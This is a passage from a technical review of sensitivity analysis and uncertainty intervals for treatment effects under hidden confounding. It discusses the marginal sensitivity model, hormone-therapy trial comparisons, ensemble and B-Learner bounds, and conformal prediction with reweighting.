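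Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, find limits on odds ratios hard to interpret, so they replace Γ with the number of hidden types of people. In data on a job-training programme, an analysis with a single type gave an effect of about 0.07. With two types, the effect had to be either 0.28 or 0.56, and with three or four, the data supported only a version of Manski's bounds. The number of types is easier to discuss than an odds ratio, but the method identifies the types from the shape of the outcome distribution, which the basic version assumes to be a mixture of normal curves. That shape doesn't reveal the types when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as recovery, because a rate of 60% could come from one type of patient or several.

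If the choice is a guess, it matters which way a wrong guess errs. Kallus and colleagues simulated treatment decisions with a known Γ and 1,000 cases. They scored each rule by the average loss it led to, with lower scores being better:

| True Γ | Assuming 1.6 | Assuming 4.5 | Ignoring confounding | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −1.65 | −1.63 | −1.60 | −1.68 |
| 4.5 | −1.51 | −1.63 | −1.36 | −1.68 |

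Guessing too high a value of Γ worsened the result by 0.02, while guessing too low worsened it by 0.12. Even a value that was much too low did better than ignoring confounding. The default in these simulations was to treat nobody, so a cautious, high guess would do more harm where withholding treatment is dangerous.

### Hormone therapy

Hormone replacement therapy offers a rare chance to test these replies on a real disagreement. Observational studies had suggested that it protected women against heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then ran a randomised trial alongside an observational study. The observational study again suggested protection, but the trial found more heart attacks among women on the therapy, and the researchers stopped it early.

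Kallus and colleagues used data on 14,266 women from the trial and 2,657 from the observational study, with 30 recorded variables, to estimate the therapy's effect on systolic blood pressure at different ages. In the observational data, the therapy seemed to lower blood pressure significantly for women aged 62 to 73. In the trial, it had no significant effect above age 67, and the estimates pointed to a benefit only for the youngest women.

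Under the marginal sensitivity model, the interval from the observational data included zero for nearly all women at Γ = 1.22. Reporting that number would have been a fair warning, since 1.22 is very little confounding. Comparing it with the effect of recorded features was less helpful. The largest change in odds from dropping one variable was 1.17, for an indicator of smoking one to four cigarettes a day. Someone who assumed that a hidden factor could change the odds by no more than 1.17 would have concluded that the benefit was real, because 1.17 is just below 1.22.

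The 1.17 is probably too low a benchmark for smoking. The indicator marks only one level of smoking, so the model could still identify heavier smokers without it. Dropping all the smoking variables at once might have changed the odds more.

### Measuring confounding with a trial

A trial can do more than contradict an observational study. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use one to calculate how much hidden confounding there must have been at the least:

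1. Estimate the average effect from the trial.
2. Choose a Γ, starting at 1, and compute the bounds from the observational data for the same mix of patients.
3. If the trial's estimate lies outside the bounds by more than chance would explain, reject that Γ and try a higher one.
4. Report the first Γ that survives.

In World B, a very large trial would find no effect. The sharp bounds first include zero at Γ = 1.5, so the method would give 1.5. But De Bartolomeis and colleagues define Γ by the hidden factor, which makes the true value 3. This estimate is a lower bound, and it reaches the true value only if the hidden factor fully determines the potential outcomes. If the factor is unrelated to the outcomes, the lower bound is 1, however strongly the factor affects treatment.

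A small trial weakens the bound further. Even with unlimited observational records, a trial with 200 patients in each group that found exactly no effect would show only that Γ is at least 1.26. With 50 in each group, the lower bound would be 1.01.

The method also assumes that patients with the same features respond to treatment equally in both studies. If they don't, it will wrongly attribute the difference to confounding. It can't detect confounding that cancels out on average, or confounding among the kinds of patients the trial excluded. If the trial enrolled nobody over 80, the observational estimates for that age group could be confounded to any degree.

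De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative. They compared the lowest Γ that the trial allows with the Γ at which the observational interval first includes zero, and flagged the study as too confounded if the trial's figure was higher:

| Outcome and women included | Observational interval reaches zero | Lowest Γ the trial allows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
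| Heart disease, up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Heart disease, no earlier use | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke, up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke, no earlier use | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

A test for the presence of any confounding would have flagged all four rows. De Bartolomeis and colleagues count the second row as a success because they regard the remaining confounding there as negligible. That reading is generous, since the row avoids being flagged by only 0.008, and an observational result that fails at a Γ of 1.017 is weak evidence anyway.

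### Why the studies disagreed

The four rows bear on a dispute about what went wrong. One explanation is that women who chose hormones were healthier or better off to begin with. Zhao and colleagues give a similar account of beta carotene, a vitamin supplement. In 1990 a review of observational data strongly supported the idea that carotenoids in the diet reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene (95% interval 3% to 36%). People who take vitamins tend to be healthier and of higher social standing, and adjusting for what researchers record may not remove the difference.

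De Bartolomeis and colleagues favour another explanation for hormones, the time since a woman started the therapy. Many women in the observational study had already used it for years, which matters if the harm comes early. Suppose 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women don't. One in ten in each group is vulnerable. In the first year, hormones cause heart attacks in half of the vulnerable women who take them, and nobody else has one. After that, hormones have no effect, and over the following years 20% of vulnerable women and 2% of the others have a heart attack.

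A trial that follows everyone from the start finds heart attacks in 7.8% of therapy users and 3.8% of non-users. An observational study that begins in the second year, and admits only women who have had no heart attack, finds them in 2.9% of users and 3.8% of non-users. The therapy appears protective because it has already removed half of the vulnerable women from the group of users. This can happen even if users were no healthier or richer than non-users at the outset. The remedy is also different. Researchers need to record when each woman started the therapy and compare new users with non-users.

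The table partly supports this. Leaving out earlier users cuts the lowest Γ for heart disease from 1.224 to 1.009, which is almost no confounding. For stroke it falls only to 1.052, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite experts who suspect that other hidden factors remain. But leaving out earlier users also shrinks the sample, which makes the test less likely to reject a low Γ, so some of the fall may be due to the smaller sample rather than less confounding.

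A third possibility is that both studies were right, but about women of different ages. If the effect depends on age, the studies can disagree without any confounding, and Kallus and colleagues mention later studies that suggest benefits for younger women. But age was recorded, and the blood-pressure estimates disagreed even at the same age, so age differences cannot fully explain that disagreement.

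### Hospitals with different habits

Often there is no trial, but De Bartolomeis and colleagues mention tests that look for hidden confounding by comparing several observational studies. These tests rely on doctors in different places choosing patients differently.

Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients as the first, but its doctors rely less on their impression of frailty and treat 60% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones. In World B, 54% of its treated patients and 46% of its untreated patients recover, so the apparent effect is 0.08. In World A, the apparent effect is 0.20, the same as at the first hospital. Records from both hospitals can therefore distinguish the two worlds, which no amount of data from one hospital could do.

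Inferring confounding from a difference between the hospitals still requires assuming that they differ in how they choose patients and not in how patients respond. A gap between 0.20 and 0.08 could also arise without confounding if the second hospital had better nursing, which would help its untreated patients catch up.

Other tests use an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. If the treated patients also had fewer falls in the month before treatment began, the groups differed from the start. Such a test would reveal the difference in frailty in World B, if frail patients fall more often and somebody recorded the falls.

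According to De Bartolomeis and colleagues, these tests detect confounding but don't measure how strong it is, so with enough data they reject even a study whose confounding is negligible. Comparing hospitals can also miss confounding completely, since two hospitals whose doctors act on frailty to the same degree will both show +0.20.

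## One interval for all the sources of ignorance

An ignorance interval from −0.14 to 0.50 is computed as if the recovery rates of 60% and 40% were exact. But a hospital can only estimate these rates from a sample, and for some patients it has hardly any comparable cases. Jesson and colleagues (2021) accounted for both problems in one interval. They started with the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which allow for hidden confounding, and widened them according to how much several trained models disagree.

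Kallus and colleagues estimated their bounds from weighted averages over similar training cases. Jesson and colleagues point out that this method doesn't show when a patient resembles nobody in the records. The method also becomes slow with many cases and inaccurate with many features.

### Building the interval

The 2021 method works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of networks to predict the whole distribution of outcomes, given a patient's features and treatment. Jesson and colleagues used five or ten networks.
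2. Train networks to estimate the propensity too, so that each member of the ensemble has both parts.
3. Choose Γ, and work out the smallest and largest weight that it allows each outcome to have.
4. For each member, draw 100 outcomes with treatment and 100 without, and find the lowest and highest averages that the weights allow.
5. Subtract these to get that member's lowest and highest effect.
6. Average the lowest effects over the members and subtract two standard deviations. Average the highest effects and add two standard deviations.

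Step 1 needs the whole distribution because hidden confounding acts through unexplained variation in the outcome. The networks describe that variation as a mixture of five normal curves. If blood pressure is around 120 in robust patients and 150 in frail ones, and nobody records frailty, the outcomes have two peaks, which a single normal curve would blur together. The simulated data had only two peaks, but Jesson and colleagues deliberately used more curves than needed because in practice nobody would know the right number.

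Step 4 is a line search. Let μ be the average predicted outcome, and let α and β be the smallest and largest weights. The highest possible average gives the weight β to every outcome above some cutoff c and α to the rest, which works out as

μ + E[(Y − μ) · 1(Y > c)] / (α/(β − α) + P(Y > c))

Here 1(Y > c) is 1 for outcomes above the cutoff and 0 for the others. The search tries different cutoffs and keeps the one with the highest result. Suppose a network draws five symptom scores, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with an average of 6. At a propensity of 0.5 and Γ = 2, the weights are 1.5 and 3:

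| Scores with the larger weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.44 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 6.75 |
| 8, 10 | 6.86 |
| 10 | 6.67 |

The average rises and then falls, so the search can stop at 6.86. The computation it needs depends on the number of draws, whereas Kallus and colleagues searched over all the training cases. Γ is used only after training, so an analyst can try many values without fitting new networks.

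With recovery as the outcome, the only useful cutoff lies between 0 and 1. The highest recovery rate with treatment is 0.6 + 0.24/(1 + 0.6), or 0.75, as in the earlier calculation.

For step 6, write L for a member's lowest effect and U for its highest. The final interval runs from

mean(L) − 2 · SD(L) to mean(U) + 2 · SD(U)

Suppose that for patients with features x, the lowest effects average −0.14 and the highest effects average 0.50 across the ensemble, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The interval then runs from −0.24 to 0.60.

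### What the convergence theorem covers

Jesson and colleagues proved that with enough data, a member's estimated bounds converge to the bounds that Γ and the true distribution of the records imply. The theorem assumes:

- unlimited data, and a patient whose features occur in the training data;
- outcomes that stay within fixed limits;
- networks whose predicted distributions, averages and propensities converge to the true ones;
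- a strong form of overlap, in which the probability of treatment stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1 even for somebody who knows the patient's potential outcomes.

These assumptions exclude patients unlike the training data and patients without overlap. For them, the method relies on disagreement among the networks, which no theorem guarantees. The result also applies only to the bounds before step 6 widens them. The limiting bounds contain the true effect only if the real confounding is no stronger than Γ allows.

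After publication, Angela Zhou and Tim Rudner pointed out inaccuracies in the paper's background section and proof, which the authors corrected. In *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions*, Jesson, Solal and colleagues (2022) also supplied a step missing from the 2021 proof. The number of draws in the line search must also grow without limit, because an average over 100 draws only approximates the average over the predicted distribution.

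### Reading the width in two parts

The interval from −0.24 to 0.60 is 0.84 wide. The distance between the average bounds, which is the allowance for confounding, accounts for 0.64 of that. The other 0.20 comes from disagreement, 0.10 at each end. If the disagreement reflected sampling error, four times as many records would halve it and reduce the total width to 0.74, but even unlimited records would not reduce it below 0.64.

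This reading works only where the networks have learned from data. When the model trained on adults receives a newborn, its networks have to extrapolate both the propensity and the distribution of outcomes. Suppose they extrapolate a propensity of 0.5 and recovery rates of 99% with treatment and 1% without. At Γ = 2, the allowance for confounding is then only 0.03, because almost no variation is left for a confounder to act through. That figure is meaningless, since the training data contained no newborns. Jesson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, calling the bounds "nonsensical" outside the training data and where overlap is lacking.

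Poor overlap need not increase the allowance for confounding either. If doctors treat 1% of patients with features x instead of half, and the recovery rates stay at 60% and 40%, the bounds at Γ = 2 are −0.13 and 0.46. The allowance for confounding falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.59, because 99% of these patients are now untreated and their recorded outcomes almost determine the average outcome without treatment.

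Poor overlap can therefore show up only as disagreement between the networks. But if they agree despite scarce data, as in the earlier example with ten treated patients, the joint interval is no wider than the bounds themselves.

Error that belongs in one part of the interval can also be counted in the other. Jiménez and colleagues found that when networks smoothed over a curve, their noise estimates included their own error. More apparent noise increases the joint interval's allowance for confounding. Some of the 0.64 could therefore come from a badly fitting model, and a better network would remove that portion without anyone measuring a new variable.

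### Tests with known effects

Jesson and colleagues first used a simulation by Kallus and colleagues, in which a hidden coin toss affects both treatment and outcome. Outcomes are costs, so treatment is worthwhile if it lowers them. The policy under test follows the rule of Kallus and colleagues, with no treatment as the default. The researchers compared the average cost of this policy with that of the best possible one, on 50 datasets of 1,000 training cases each. The table gives the mean squared difference, multiplied by 100, for the joint interval and then for the older kernel method:

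| True Γ | Assuming 1.65 | Assuming 2.72 | Assuming 4.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.99 |
| 2.72 | 0.71 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.81 |
| 4.48 | 3.99 / 3.33 | 0.75 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.52 |

With the right Γ, the joint interval had errors of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13, compared with 0.10, 0.25 and 0.52 for the kernel method. The joint interval also did better when Γ was too high. When Γ was too low, the kernel method had the smaller error in all three cases, although the 95% intervals overlap. The errors are squared differences, so 3.99 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.20 in average cost, and 0.13 to a gap of about 0.04.

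The simulation favoured a correct guess of Γ, because its hidden factor always changed the odds of treatment by exactly as much as Γ allows. Real confounding would probably be strong for some patients and weak for others.

The next test replaced the single recorded feature with an image. In HC-MNIST, each picture of a handwritten digit corresponds to a number between −2 and 2, which depends on the digit and the picture's brightness. That number serves as the recorded feature in the same simulation, so the networks had to work it out from the image. They trained on 35,000 images. With the right Γ, the policy's average cost was −1.40, −1.40 and −1.38 at the three levels of confounding, close to the ideal of −1.41. Most wrong values of Γ gave costs between −1.36 and −1.30. One result, −1.98 for a Γ that was far too low, is better than the ideal and is probably a misprint. Jesson and colleagues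 report no results for the kernel method because it couldn't handle the full dataset and gave no sensible results on part of it.

These two tests show that the method can find good policies with complex inputs when somebody supplies the right Γ, but not that it detects several kinds of ignorance at once.

### Deferring by the joint interval

The third experiment addressed that question with IHDP, the data on home visits to infants, in which overlap is poor. The researchers hid from the networks whether the mother was married when the child was born. This feature was among those most closely associated with treatment, and it still influenced the simulated outcomes.

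The method then had to decide which children to refer to an expert. For each child, the researchers found the smallest Γ at which the joint interval includes zero, and they deferred the children with the lowest values first. Here is how such a ranking would work for four groups of patients, if doctors treat half of each group and disagreement is the same at every Γ:

| Recovery with and without treatment | Standard deviation across the ensemble | Γ at which the interval reaches zero |
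|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 1.50 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.21 | 1.23 |

The hospital would defer the third group first, since the networks' disagreement alone is enough to put its effect in doubt. The second and fourth groups are equally urgent. The second has a modest effect that a fairly weak confounder could explain. The fourth seems to benefit much more, but the networks disagree about how much.

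Jesson and colleagues compared this ranking with three others on 1,000 simulated versions of the data, each with 75 test children. One used only disagreement, as in their 2020 paper, and another used only the allowance for confounding, leaving out the standard deviations. Both reduced the share of wrong recommendations among the children they kept, and the joint interval reduced it further. The third, the kernel method, did poorly with so many features.

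This is good evidence that disagreement and the allowance for confounding each contain information the other lacks, at least in data with both problems. It is weaker evidence that the interval is wide enough. Deferral depends only on how the method ranks the children, and intervals that were much too narrow for every child could still produce the same ranking.

### One width, several remedies

A small randomised trial could produce the same interval as the hospital's records. In a trial, Γ is 1 because chance decides who receives treatment. If the networks' estimates of the effect have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.21, the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.60. More patients would narrow the trial's interval, but they would take at most 0.20 off the hospital's, which is 0.84 wide. To narrow it further, the hospital needs to find out what its doctors see that the records omit. A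 reader can't tell from the endpoints alone which remedy is needed.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) separates statistical uncertainty from causal uncertainty, which comes mainly from possible hidden confounding. The user sets a confidence level for the first and an assumed strength of confounding for the second. An analyst could then vary one parameter at a time and see how the bounds change.

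Jesson (2023), in *Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale*, similarly distinguishes statistical uncertainty from structural uncertainty, which arises from imprecise knowledge of what causes what. Jesson notes that statistical uncertainty is informative only if the model of the world is right. This limit also applies to the 2021 method.

Jesson and colleagues chose the two standard deviations as a conventional Bayesian confidence level. They would correspond to about 95% if the members were draws from the correct distribution of plausible models and their bounds followed a normal curve. Networks that differ only in their random starts need not satisfy either condition. Even under ideal conditions, a standard deviation estimated from ten members would typically be off by about a quarter. The method does not guarantee that the interval contains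 the true effect for any stated share of patients.

The 2022 paper replaced the standard deviations with a bootstrap, which resamples the records, fits a model to each resample, and takes percentiles of the resulting bounds. This captures some of the variation between datasets.

A wrong Γ becomes a bigger problem with more data. In World B, the true effect is zero and Γ is 1.5 under the 2021 paper's definition. If the hospital assumes 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.39 and wrongly excludes zero. With unlimited data, it narrows to between 0.11 and 0.29, so its lower end is even further from zero.

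The interval also doesn't account for changes after training in how outcomes depend on patients' features and treatment. The 2021 paper counts covariate shift as a form of insufficient similarity, so patients with unusual features should get wider intervals if the networks disagree about them. But the patients at the second hospital, which has better nursing, look the same as those at the first. Suppose a trial at the first hospital had given an interval from 0.10 to 0.30. The effect at the second hospital is 0.05, and nothing in the calculation would widen the interval to include it. Γ limits only what is assumed about how doctors chose patients in the past, so raising it can't replace an assumption about how outcomes may change.

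### Tighter bounds for the same assumption

The joint interval allows for confounding with the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which later work tightened to sharp bounds. At Γ = 2, the sharp bounds for the running example are −0.10 and 0.40, so 0.14 of the 0.64 width allowed for confounding covers effects that the records rule out. If disagreement stayed the same, sharp bounds would narrow the joint interval to between −0.20 and 0.50.

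The B-Learner, the method of Oprescu and colleagues, estimates these sharp bounds. Its reasoning for the highest recovery rate with treatment goes like this:

1. Half of the patients received treatment, and their recovery rate is known to be 0.60.
2. For the untreated half, the highest possible rate with treatment is a blend of two averages. One is the average outcome of all treated patients, with weight 1/Γ. The other is the average of the best 1/(Γ + 1) of their outcomes, with weight 1 − 1/Γ.
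3. At Γ = 2, the best third of treated patients all recovered, so the blend is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.80.
4. Over both halves, the highest rate is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 0.70, instead of the 0.75 that the line search finds.

The older calculation also reweights patients whose outcome with treatment the hospital has already observed, and the B-Learner leaves those outcomes alone.

The method has to estimate the propensity, the cutoff for the best outcomes and the average beyond that cutoff. Oprescu and colleagues arrange the calculation so that it multiplies errors in the propensity by errors in the blended average. If each is off by 0.1, together they contribute an error of around 0.01. A wrong cutoff tends to make the bounds too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow. Any kind of model can make these estimates, including random forests, which average many decision trees.

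In simulations with up to 12,800 cases, a B-Learner built from random forests did about as well as a version given the true propensities and outcome distributions, once it had more than a few hundred cases. A B-Learner built from the same networks as the 2021 method estimated the upper bound about as well as that method did. B-Learners that used networks or kernels for the first stage and a random forest for the second did better than either older method.

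On the IHDP data with marital status hidden, the network version and the 2021 method made recommendation errors at very similar rates. Oprescu and colleagues left ensembles out of every method to save computing time, so their comparison tested only the allowance for confounding. It doesn't show what sharp bounds would add to the full joint interval.

The B-Learner was also applied to 9,915 people in a 1991 American survey to study how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects savings. Analysts who assumed no hidden confounding had found a strong positive effect. At low values of Γ, most lower bounds on the effect were above zero. At Γ = 1.82, about half were negative, so the data could no longer establish that eligibility raised those people's savings.

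### Doses and clouds

The 2021 method handles only treatments that a patient either gets or doesn't get. In 2022 Jesson and colleagues extended it to treatments that vary in amount, such as the dose of a drug. The probability of receiving exactly 37.2 milligrams is zero, so the model uses probability densities. Odds don't work here, because a density p can be greater than 1, which would make 1 − p negative. The new limit is

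1/Λ ≤ p(t | x) / p(t | y, x) ≤ Λ

where t is the dose and y is the outcome a patient would have at that dose. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. The line search works as before, with 1/(Λ² − 1) in place of α/(β − α).

Density ratios are hard to judge, so the researchers translate Λ into a number more familiar to experts, a share of the unexplained range of outcomes. If outcomes at some dose could lie between 0 and 100, and a given Λ allows the average to lie between 41 and 48, the share is 7%.

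The paper's main application is the effect of air pollution on clouds. Tiny particles called aerosols make cloud droplets smaller, which can make clouds brighter and longer-lasting. The size of this effect matters for climate forecasts. Weather influences both the aerosols and the clouds, and satellites record it only partly. The researchers used daily satellite averages from the Pacific off South America, with aerosol amount as the dose and cloud optical thickness as the outcome.

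The range of possible effects widened quickly as Λ increased. Λ = 1.1 corresponded to 4% of the unexplained range, 1.2 to 7% and 1.6 to 15%. Within the values examined, the data were compatible both with aerosols thickening clouds considerably and with aerosols having little effect. At Λ of about 1.22, the upper bound agreed with aircraft measurements, which may mean that satellite studies need to adjust for more variables.

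So the analysis didn't settle the dispute, but it showed how little confounding would leave it unresolved. The satellite measure is also only a proxy for the aerosols, which differ in size and chemistry. Jesson and colleagues describe their model as a simplified test of the method and ask for experts to validate its results further.

### Other ways to limit confounding

Γ limits how much a hidden factor may change anyone's odds of treatment, but other kinds of limit are possible. *A Neural Framework for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) presents a single method that works for many of them. Their earlier paper, *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023), covered yes-or-no and continuous treatments, but only for limits of the same type as Γ.

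The newer method describes confounding as a shift in the hidden factor. In the frailty example, 75% of treated patients are robust, compared with 50% of all patients. The recovery rate among treated patients is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60%. If doctors treated everyone, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 50%. In both cases, 70% of robust patients and 30% of frail patients recover, and only the mix of patients changes. A sensitivity model limits how far the mix may shift.

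The method first trains a network to turn random numbers, which stand in for the hidden factor, into outcomes that match the records. A second network then shifts the distribution of those numbers as far as the chosen limit allows, to find the highest or lowest effect. Frauen and colleagues proved that keeping the first network fixed does not rule out the most extreme effect. On two simulated datasets of 10,000 cases, their bounds almost matched the known optimal bounds for Γ-type limits.

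They also compared different limits on records of 14,719 intensive-care patients, to which they added an invented hidden confounder and an invented outcome. The treatment was mechanical ventilation. For each type of limit, they chose the smallest parameter that guaranteed coverage of the true effect for half of the test patients:

| Type of limit | Parameter | Patients covered | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
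| Marginal sensitivity model (Γ) | 5.48 | 91% | 0.77 |
| Rosenbaum's model | 14.42 | 79% | 0.56 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 86% | 0.83 |
| Hellinger | 0.18 | 83% | 0.63 |
| Chi-squared | 0.68 | 67% | 0.41 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.25 | 54% | 0.31 |

The last four limit an average over the hidden factor rather than its most extreme value. In these data, the Γ-type interval was two and a half times as wide as the Kullback–Leibler one and covered far more patients than the target. A hospital couldn't choose the form of the limit by comparing coverage, because it doesn't know the true effects.

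The same method can bound the probability of several outcomes occurring together. For one patient who had not received ventilation, Frauen and colleagues asked how likely it was that ventilation would lead to both a heart rate above 115 and a blood pressure above 90. In the worst case, this probability was moderate at Γ = 2 and much larger at Γ = 4. Separate intervals for heart rate and blood pressure would not give the chance of both at once.

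*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses the same general class of limits with a network trained in advance on many datasets, so a hospital needn't train its own. Young's experiments give reason for caution about adding a disagreement term to such a method, because networks trained that way came to agree almost perfectly about a case on which their data contained no information.

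## Prediction intervals under bounded confounding and shift

Jesson and colleagues' joint interval has no guaranteed success rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, produces intervals with a guaranteed success rate for any model and sample size. But these intervals are meant to contain the next patient's outcome, not the average effect of a treatment.

### Nineteen past errors

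Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train any model on part of the records.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of other patients, called calibration cases, and note the size of each error.
3. Sort the n errors. For 90% coverage, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
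4. Add this error to the prediction for the next patient, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure after treatment, and its errors on 19 calibration patients are 1 through 16, then 18, 21 and 30 points. A 90% interval uses the error at position 0.9 × 20 = 18 in this list, which is 21 points. If the model predicts 130 for the next patient, the interval runs from 109 to 151.

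The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. The 19 calibration errors and the next patient's unknown error make 20 in total. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It falls outside the interval only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 10%. This holds even for a bad model, though its larger errors make the intervals wider. With fewer than nine calibration errors, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the interval has to be infinite.

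The 90% coverage is an average over the sets of 19 calibration patients the hospital might have drawn. For one particular set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points. With 1,000 calibration patients, which Memmesheimer and colleagues say is often sufficient in practice, it differs by about one point.

### A wide interval can be all noise

Suppose blood pressure after treatment has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 10 among patients with features x. With data on 1,000 such patients, the hospital can estimate the mean to within about half a point. A 90% interval for the next patient still runs from about 114 to 146 because patients with the same features differ, and even a perfect model with unlimited data would give the same interval.

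Intervals for one patient's treatment effect are wider still. A simple method combines a 95% interval for each potential outcome. If the average without treatment is 140, with the same standard deviation, the resulting interval for the effect runs from −49 to +29. Yet the records are compatible with a drug that lowers everybody's blood pressure by exactly 10 points, in which case the entire width comes from noise in the outcomes. We cannot tell from the data whether the effect is the same for everybody, because they never contain both outcomes for the same patient.

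For a yes-or-no outcome, the method gives a set of possible answers. If 60% of treated patients recover, a set that contains only "recovers" is right 60% of the time, so a 90% set must also contain "does not recover", which makes it valid but useless.

The size of a set is therefore a poor measure of a model's ignorance. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes that sets can grow because labels are ambiguous or because the model generalises badly. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) looked for epistemic uncertainty in the difference in size between split and full conformal sets. Full conformal prediction refits the model with the new patient included, once for each possible outcome. The extra training data make the sets smaller, but fitting the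 model to each candidate outcome can make them larger. The second effect shrinks as data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should.

### Who gets the 90%

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for 80% of patients and 20 points for the rest, and the model predicts everyone's mean correctly. An interval of 14 points on either side of the prediction covers 90% of patients overall, but it covers more than 99% of the stable group and only 52% of the variable one.

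Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible x from a finite sample without further assumptions. A hospital can partly remedy this by calibrating separately for each group it has recorded, if each group has enough patients. It can also train the model to predict a low and a high quantile of the outcome instead of its mean, and use the calibration errors to widen or narrow that range. The intervals then vary with x. Neither remedy helps if an unrecorded factor such as frailty separates the stable patients from the variable ones.

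### Reweighting the errors

A covariate shift, in which only the mix of patients changes, breaks exchangeability, but the hospital can measure the change and correct for it by applying the reweighting described earlier to the calibration errors. In that example, patients over 80 had a weight of 2 and everyone else had a weight of 0.89.

Suppose the two largest of the 19 errors, 21 and 30, came from the only two calibration patients over 80, and the next patient is also over 80. The weights total 21.1, including 2 for the new patient, whose unknown error counts as infinite. Errors up to 21 have 81% of the weight, and errors up to 30 have just over 90%, so the cutoff rises from 21 to 30.

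The same correction works for predicting treatment outcomes when there is no hidden confounding. To predict how everybody would fare with treatment, the analyst weights each treated patient by one over the propensity. Poor overlap can then make an interval infinite. If the 19 calibration patients have a propensity of 0.5 and the new patient has one of 0.01, the new patient has 72% of the weight, and no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage. An infinite interval is a more useful warning than a narrow one from models that happen to agree. But with 999 calibration patients like those 19, the new patient would have only 5% of the weight and the interval would be finite, even though none of the 999 resembles the new patient. The guarantee would still hold only on average across patients.

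### Worst-case weights for hidden confounding

With hidden confounding, the correct weights also depend on unrecorded variables. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, use the sensitivity parameter Γ to bound the weights. At a propensity of 0.5 and Γ = 2, each weight lies between 1.5 and 3, as in Kallus and colleagues. For any proposed cutoff, the worst case gives the smallest weight to every error up to the cutoff, and the largest to every error above it and to the new patient. The method chooses the lowest cutoff with at least 90% of the weight at or below it in that worst case.

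With the 19 errors, a cutoff of 21 has 18 × 1.5 = 27 of a total weight of 33, or 82%. A cutoff of 30 has 28.5 of 31.5, or just over 90%. At Γ = 3, even the largest error isn't enough, and the interval is infinite. With many calibration patients, a perfect model and a standard deviation of 10, the results are:

| Γ | Percentile of past errors used | Interval around the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | ±16.4 |
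| 2 | 94.7 | ±19.4 |
| 3 | 96.4 | ±21.0 |

Most of the width at Γ = 2 comes from noise, and the allowance for confounding adds only 3 points on each side. Jin and colleagues give a second procedure, whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, rather than on average across them. With unlimited data, its interval at Γ = 2 would be only ±18.3.

The guarantee assumes that:

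- the patients are independent draws from one population, and treating one does not affect another;
- overlap holds;
- the hidden factor changes the odds of treatment by no more than Γ, measured against the average for patients with features x;
- the analyst knows the propensity. If it is an estimate, coverage can fall short, but only to the extent that the estimated limits fail to enclose the true weights.

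A treated person's outcome with treatment is already known, so the method only has to predict their outcome without treatment. For each person, Jin and colleagues report the smallest Γ at which the interval for the effect includes zero. They applied this to data modelled on a trial in which students were taught that ability can grow, using about 4,650 untreated students for calibration and about 2,250 treated students for testing. With one-sided 90% intervals, the first procedure found a benefit for 19.6% of the treated students at Γ = 1, 6.8% at Γ = 2 and 3.5% at Γ = 3.

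Even if the lessons had helped nobody, the method could have flagged up to 10% of treated students, because some did unusually well. The 19.6% flagged at Γ = 1 is well above that, so some of the benefits are probably real if there was no hidden confounding. The 6.8% flagged at Γ = 2 is below 10%, so the guarantee allows for every one of those flags to be wrong. In simulations where effects varied between people, Jin and colleagues found no false flags, which suggests that the method is usually more cautious than it needs to be. Still, a school that wanted to act on the flags would need a guarantee about the flagged students as a group, which the researchers left to a companion paper.

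### Separate allowances for two shifts

At a new hospital, both the mix of patients and the relation between features and outcomes may differ. Ai and Ren (2024) treat these two changes separately in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*. They reweight the errors to account for the new mix of patients, which is observable from the patients' features. For the change in the relation between features and outcomes, they assume a limit ρ on how far the distribution of outcomes may shift for any type of patient, and aim for more than 90% coverage to compensate.

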